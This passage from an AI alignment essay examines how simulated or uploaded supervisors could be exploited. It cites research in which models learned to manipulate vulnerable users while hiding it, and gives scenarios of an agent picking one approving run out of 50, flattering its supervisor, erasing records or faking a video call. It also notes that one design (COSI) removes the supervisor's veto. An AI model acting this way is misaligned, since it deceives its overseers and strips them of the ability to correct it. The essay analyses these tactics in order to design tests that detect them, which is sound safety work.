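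*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted those results well too, and correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline. It is still unclear how much collecting more human judgements would help. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Without such a law, designers cannot calculate how many of a supervisor's ratings they would need to make her simulation safe to optimise against.

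These experiments took the "true" score from a model, not from people. The 2022 study used the gold model, and the 2024 study used GPT-4's preferences. The results show what happens when training exploits the differences between one model and another. Real people differ from their simulations in less orderly ways, and they change their minds, so if people set the true score, the curve could turn down earlier or have a different shape.

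*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to such behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to catch, because an inspector who reads 50 conversations with randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

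Further safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad conversations reduced the manipulation in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making it subtler. Williams and Carroll designed some of the users to be easy to manipulate, so the study does not measure how many real people are this vulnerable. But it shows that a model can learn to treat its approvers differently according to their weaknesses, and that a high average rating can hide this.

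None of these experiments tested an evaluator against an agent as far beyond it as an AGI might be beyond its supervisors. Extending the curves to that case would be a mistake, because d measures how much an agent's behaviour has changed, not how well the agent understands its evaluator. Ordinary training finds an evaluator's errors by trial and error, which usually changes the model a good deal. An AGI that already understood how a simulated supervisor judged plans might need to change only one sentence in a report to exploit the supervisor's errors.

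### Brain emulation

An upload could avoid some of the weaknesses of digital twins because it would reproduce the brain processes that produce a person's answers, rather than infer those answers from what she has said and what people generally say. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides brain emulation into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model with some form of body.

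Scientists have complete wiring maps only for small nervous systems. They published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and finished one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000, in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring map is not enough to simulate a brain, because it does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how learning changes the connections. Modellers have had to estimate much of this even for the worm.

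Neuroscientists used a fly's wiring map to build a model of its whole brain with simplified neurons, then switched on the neurons that detect sugar. The model predicted which other neurons would become active and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding, and experiments on living flies largely confirmed the predictions. But all healthy flies feed, so the experiment tested whether the model behaves like flies in general, not whether it behaves like the particular fly whose brain was mapped. A simulated supervisor would have to match a particular person, and digital twins do badly on tests of that.

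Recording a living person's brain in enough detail is another obstacle. Scanners that work from outside the skull, such as fMRI, can follow activity across the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that emulation needs invasive techniques, which few supervisors would agree to have used on their whole brain. This limitation also affects Christiano's 2012 definition, which starts from images of a person's brain, because the model would have to infer a great deal about the person that ordinary scans don't capture.

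In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018), Collins judged that simulating a human brain was not feasible with the data and computers of the time, but thought researchers could emulate an insect within 20 years. The fly model is partial progress towards that intermediate goal. No comparable model exists for a whole human brain, and there is no sound basis for predicting when one will.

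Even a perfect upload of a supervisor would be as easy to mislead as she is. If she were among the few people who respond to flattery, her upload would too, and an AGI with access to the upload could find out which flattery worked before speaking to her.

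## Tests for telling a legitimate evaluator from a fabricated one

An upload can be perfectly faithful to the supervisor and still give a worthless verdict, even if nobody misleads it. Suppose the agent shows an exact upload of her a plan to cut the number of safety inspections. A person's answer to a hard question can depend on what she happens to think of first, so the upload doesn't answer the same way every time. It approves this plan in 10% of runs and refuses in the other 90%. The agent runs it 50 times and tells the company about one run that ended in a yes. The chance that at least one run does so is

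1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

Every run was faithful, and the real supervisor might have said the same words that day. But the agent fabricated the approval by selecting a run that said yes. Even seven runs would have given it a better than even chance of at least one yes.

Selecting a yes from many runs removes almost all of its value as evidence. Suppose half of all plans are good, and the upload approves good plans in 90% of runs and bad ones in 10%. Approval in a single run raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 90%. If the agent reports a yes whenever any of 50 runs produces one, the chance rises only to 50.1%.

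An agent may be able to get a simulated supervisor's approval by choosing the simulation's starting conditions rather than relying on luck. In her notes, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy observes that an AI which only imitates people could still outperform them by controlling the starting conditions, for example by "simulating a human on a good day". She is describing a way to produce better work, but an agent could use the same control to pick a day when the supervisor was tired or eager to please. One run would then be enough, so an inspector would find no discarded refusals.

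The company could demand the results of all 50 runs. The agent might respond by changing a word of the plan before each run and claiming that it tested 50 different plans. The company can hardly forbid the agent to look for plans that the upload likes, since that is partly what the upload is for. But the company can run the upload again on the chosen plan, and the upload will approve it only about one time in ten.

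### Likeness to a real person

The simplest test compares the evaluator with the person it is supposed to represent. The supervisor and her upload could separately answer the same new questions, and the company could check how often they agree. This would expose a crude imitation, such as a digital twin that returns the average person's opinion, but not the one run out of 50 that approved, because that run came from an exact copy.

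The test can also favour the wrong evaluator. Suppose the supervisor changes her mind about inspections after an accident kills a colleague. An upload made from her five years ago may now agree with her recorded opinions more closely than she does, but that does not make the upload the more legitimate approver.

The standard for whether a mind is enough like a person to count at all can shift. Byrnes gives the example of bees in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Someone may regard bees as automatons, then start caring about them after reading a blog post or noticing that friends and idols care. An AGI that could write persuasive posts could therefore influence which minds meet the standard.

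### Power over whether the agent was built

Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses a fact about the past instead of likeness. The AI serves the people who could have prevented it from existing. To find them, the AI, G, considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each hypothesis Θ, it works out which programs are running, in brains as well as computers, and which of those programs are agents with goals. This relies on the theory in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which describes a mathematical operation that roughly determines which computations the physical universe carries out.

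Another agent, H, is a precursor of G under Θ if there is some policy σ, meaning a complete rule for how to act, such that

if H followed σ, G's program would never run.

A precursor is an agent that could have stopped G from being built, such as an engineer who could have cancelled the project. A mind that G creates does not qualify, because nothing it does could have done so. Kosoy notes that an agent whose existence depends on G's choices does not appear in the calculation at all.

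G then classifies the precursors. It ignores animals and earlier AIs. If a hypothesis includes a hostile precursor, such as an alien who runs G inside a simulation, G discards the whole hypothesis. Under the remaining hypotheses, it infers what the human precursors want and acts on some combination of their goals. It never counts approvals, so a thousand minds that approved of it would not help it. Brainwashing the supervisor would not help either, because the precursor is the supervisor as she was before the brainwashing.

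Kosoy points out a possible flaw in the definition. If Θ already implies that H creates G, then supposing that H does something else contradicts Θ, and the calculation fails. The definition might therefore miss the people we can be most certain built the AI. She suggests also examining vaguer versions of Θ that leave open whether G is created. She had no concrete plan for the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science.

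The definition also admits too many people. It could include the supervisor's great-grandmother, who could have prevented the project by staying childless if it depended on the supervisor. Kosoy worried that the AI would have to serve every human who ever lived. Her later design narrows the choice to one user. She called it Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation, or COSI. A superimitator takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals more effectively.

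The designers might identify the user to the AI by starting it in a room with her, where she reads everything it writes and it watches her through a camera. No other agent has such a short loop of mutual influence with the AI so early in its history. The room must contain no other agents, or the designers risk what Kosoy calls the AI version of *The Fly*, a film about a scientist whose experiment fuses him with an insect. The AI imitates the user only as she was before it began to influence her, so it has no incentive to change her.

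COSI treats a person as a program whose past reveals a policy that also covers situations she never met. This would defeat the trick with 50 runs, because the upload's policy includes its tendency to refuse the inspection plan nine times in ten, and a single chance approval would not change that tendency.

The AI would still have to infer her goals correctly. Any behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* favours explanations that account for much of the behaviour without being contrived. Kosoy conjectured that in an idealised case the answer would be unique in an important sense. She later added that it was false as stated, though other versions of the conjecture might be true.

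An AI that came to believe it was living in a simulation might also serve a false user supplied by the simulators. Kosoy hopes to prove that the AI and the real user would converge on similar beliefs. Anyone who simulated the AI's view of the room in detail would also have to simulate the user, so the user should take seriously the possibility that she is in a simulation too. This is still a conjecture. A crude simulation of the user might fool the AI without being good enough for the user to recognise as herself.

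COSI is still a research programme. In 2023 Kosoy described the design as informal and planned to move from toy models to more realistic ones before anyone built it. A later edit reports an apparently satisfactory answer to one technical problem that might have made the AI ignore a user's wish that certain computations not run, such as simulations of people suffering. ALTER (2025), an Israeli organisation that had worked with Kosoy's team, reports that the team is now a separate organisation with additional support. Kosoy was recruiting researchers in January 2026. She hopes a superintelligence will eventually use COSI or a successor, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on scaled-down models, and only once rival projects have made it infeasible to wait longer.

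### A place in real history

Tamsin Leake's QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, picks out a real episode in someone's life. Suppose the supervisor receives a file q on Monday and saves another file, a, a week later. The designers then give an AI a goal that depends on

A(q′) = the file she would have saved if q′ had arrived instead of q.

The AI reasons about how a real woman in a real office would have handled a different question, and it never has to meet her.

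*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a "carver" function that splits a possible world into the question file and everything else, so that another file can take the question's place. In most worlds the same carving would return garbage. The hope is that enough carvings work for the right answers to outweigh the noise. The two files serve as coordinates for finding the supervisor, not as a sample of her opinions, so one pair may be enough.

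The person in a QACI interval finishes her week before the AI acts, so the AI cannot flatter her during it or replace her with someone more agreeable. She also doesn't have to spend centuries alone, which is a problem with Christiano's 2012 definition. If a week is too short, she could pass a further question to another interval. *The qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists posts that treat QACI as a way to carry out a long reflection.

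The AGI's goal has to specify the real evaluator, not an impostor. If the file q consists of 1,000 random bits, the chance that another file matches it by accident is about 1 in 10^301, but someone who knows q could still copy it. A commenter warned that aliens could fake the whole scene, as they could with the brain data in Christiano's definition.

An evaluator's real place in history also doesn't make the question fair. If an agent could word q′ in 50 ways and use only the answer it liked, it would again be selecting approvals. The designers would have to fix the question, or the rule for producing it, as carefully as they fix the choice of person.

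At the research organisation Orthogonal, Leake and Persson wrote out the goal as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. A 2024 version of Leake's index covers how to locate the files, how to formalise the goal and how an AI with such a goal would run over time. This is theory, and no working system is known. One critic expects that an AI would have to be strongly superintelligent to pursue such a goal at all. If so, the designers could not learn much by testing a weak version first.

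### Independence

The selection example suggests a more direct test. An evaluator passes if the agent and anyone else involved would still have made it, kept it and reported its verdict even if the verdict had been the opposite. This test is an inference from the reasons fabricated approval is worthless, not a published proposal.

The approving run fails the test because the agent would have suppressed a refusal. A mind built to approve also fails. The supervisor passes, even if the company hired her for her good judgement, because she would have kept her job after refusing this plan.

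People outside the agent's control could enforce the test by choosing the upload's starting state, announcing that only the next run will count, and publishing the result whether or not the upload approves. This would prevent the agent from choosing among the upload's answers, though the agent could still tailor the plan to the upload.

Without such a procedure, inspectors have to establish what the agent would have done after a refusal, and its record may not show this. Suppose the supervisor refuses 20% of ordinary plans, but her upload approves 100 plans in a row. If these were ordinary plans, the chance of that would be about 1 in 5 billion, so something has changed. The 100 approvals are consistent with the agent having hidden refusals, but also with it having learned what the supervisor wants and stopped proposing plans she would refuse, as the designers hoped.

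The test also misses flattery. If the agent flatters the supervisor into approving, it has not affected whether she exists or whether the company hears from her, so she still passes.

### Uniqueness

Another test checks that nobody counts twice. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur studied networks whose members know one another only through messages. One participant can pose as many, which he called a Sybil attack. The network can limit this by giving every supposed member a computing task at the same moment, but a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pose as about ρ members. If the network tests members at different times, one machine can pass for any number of false identities.

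Existing members of a network could vouch for newcomers, but this fails once enough of those vouching are false. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. In such a network, an AGI with 10,000 times the computing power of a supervisor's laptop could pass as 10,000 supervisors.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a version of the missing authority in 2024. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one "personhood credential". The holder could prove to a website that she was a real person without revealing which one, and websites could not combine their records to trace her. The scheme relies on AI systems' inability to pass for a human face to face or break modern cryptography.

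Both assumptions are less safe against an AGI. Even if they held, a credential would prove only that some person once received it. She might since have sold it, had it stolen or let the agent answer for her. An upload has no body, so it could not appear at the issuer's office to get one. A credential can keep the agent from inventing citizens, but it cannot settle whether the dying supervisor's upload should take her place.

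### Ratification by living people

The supervisor could also decide for herself whether an upload speaks for her. Suppose she asks the agent to make one so that she can take a year's leave. She reads the upload's decisions every month and can end its authority at any time. If she accepts its verdicts on these terms, who made the upload matters less. This test is also an inference, consistent with the argument that living people should choose how much authority to give an idealised judge.

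The weakness of relying on ratification is that an agent can persuade people to ratify a bad evaluator. In her notes, Kosoy proposes possible safeguards for a project that builds an aligned superintelligence without wide international backing. The project would commit never to make people predictably regret having supported it or not opposed it. It would use superhuman persuasion only to make valid arguments for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it was persuading. A reader pointed out that these commitments left room to punish people who had failed to support the project, and Kosoy agreed that it should make no threats.

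Another reader asked how the AI should decide what is in someone's interests. A North Korean soldier might end up in a miserable job if the AI persuaded him to defect, but he would raise his children in a poor country if it persuaded him to stay loyal. The supervisor's case is easier, but the agent could still sincerely believe that trusting the upload was best for her.

The rule for ending ratification also affects the agent's incentives. If the upload keeps its authority until the person who ratified it revokes it, the agent benefits from keeping her busy or ignorant. If the authority lapses unless she renews it each year, the agent has to keep winning her over, and her death ends the arrangement unless somebody else can renew it.

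Ratification conflicts with COSI, because COSI gives the supervisor no veto. Kosoy doubts that corrigibility is a natural enough concept to build an AI around. Once a COSI AI is confident about the user's goals, it follows her later instructions only as far as those goals require. If the user withdraws her support for a plan, the AI may treat this as a mistake because it understands her better than she understands herself. The AI might be right, but she would have no way to stop it if it were wrong.

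### Seven cases

To compare the tests, suppose the supervisor is alive and keeps her own vote. She joined the project early enough to have stopped it, and she saved the answer file that QACI needs. She has accepted both of her uploads as speaking for her. The agent made one of them and reports everything that upload says. The company started a copy of the agent to review plans and can dismiss that copy. Kosoy and Leake designed their tests to define an AI's goal, not to grade approvers, so the verdicts below are inferences.

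| Evaluator | Likeness | Power over the agent's creation | Place in real history | Independence | Uniqueness | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Her upload, made before the agent existed | Pass | Depends | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| An upload the agent made at her request | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The one approving run out of 50 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
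| A new mind designed to approve | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A copy of the agent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent's internal model of her | Depends | Fail | Fail | Depends | Fail | Depends |

The supervisor passes every test, but she might still pass most of them after the agent flattered or drugged her. PreDCA and QACI avoid this problem only because they rely on her past rather than on what she says now.

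The older upload has power over the agent's creation only if it was running at the time and could have stopped the project, which a scan in a hospital freezer could not have done. The upload fails QACI's test for a less important reason: the designers gave the question to the woman, though they could have given it to the upload.

The tests disagree most about the upload that the agent made at her request. It may be identical to the hospital's upload, and she has accepted it. PreDCA and QACI exclude it because they are meant to ensure that nothing the agent does can add an approver. This strictness makes sense if the agent's reward depends on how many minds approve. If the upload only stands in for her while she is on leave, excluding it deprives her of a representative she chose, and it would be better to check carefully how the agent made it.

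The approving run passes only the likeness test. The supervisor agreed to let the upload speak for her, but she did not agree to let the agent discard the upload's refusals. Ratification protects her only if she knows about the other 49 runs, because otherwise she has no reason to object.

Used alone, the uniqueness test gives perverse results. The mind designed to approve passes because nobody like it has voted yet, whereas a faithful upload of the supervisor fails because the supervisor already has a vote. The agent could build a thousand agreeable minds, all different, and all of them would pass. A personhood credential would exclude them, but it would also exclude every upload. Uniqueness is more useful for deciding how many votes an accepted evaluator gets, which is also the purpose of the rules for sharing a vote among copies.

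The copy of the agent passes three tests: it would have reported a refusal, nobody has counted it before, and the company can dismiss it. It may still be a terrible judge because it shares any mistaken aim the agent has, so it is useful to also require that an evaluator resemble the supervisor.

How the agent's internal model of the supervisor does on these tests depends on the design, and it may or may not be accurate. It fails the independence test if the agent can revise it after an unwelcome verdict. The supervisor can meaningfully accept it only if somebody can show her how it produces its verdicts. An AI built on PreDCA or QACI would need some such model of her, but only to estimate the right answer, and the model would have no authority of its own.

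### Who would apply the tests

In PreDCA, COSI and QACI, the AI itself applies the test. As with Christiano's definition, an AI that has the intended goal gains nothing by misidentifying the people it should serve, but the designers must first give it that goal. An AI with a different goal could go through the same procedure and report whichever result suited it.

Outside inspectors need evidence the agent cannot alter. If the agent ran an upload 50 times and erased the records of 49 runs, a meter on its computers might still show about 50 times the computation that one run requires. The inspectors could also run the upload themselves. In 20 fresh runs, they would expect about 2 approvals if the upload approves the plan 10% of the time, and about 18 if it approves the plan 90% of the time. If the upload is a person, there is also a moral objection to each of these runs.

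For this the inspectors need a copy that the agent has not touched. The hospital could keep the original scan offline and publish a cryptographic hash of it, so anyone could detect a later change. The upload the agent made has no such original. While the supervisor is alive, the inspectors can compare the upload with her or have the hospital scan her again. After her death, they would have only the agent's account and whatever records she left.

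The company can prepare much of this evidence before it switches the agent on. It can store scans, issue credentials and record who had the power to stop the project. Later events, such as a supervisor dying, changing her mind or asking for a new upload, are harder to document because by then the agent may run the hospital's computers and carry everyone's messages. The agent could fake a video call in which the supervisor confirms that she ratified her own upload.

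If the agent controls the meters, the scans and the messages, a clean record is equally likely whether the evaluator is legitimate or fabricated, so inspectors learn nothing from it. The company should then disregard simulated approvals and ask the supervisor in person, in a room where the agent can neither listen nor speak. The company also has to give her information about the plan that did not come from the agent.
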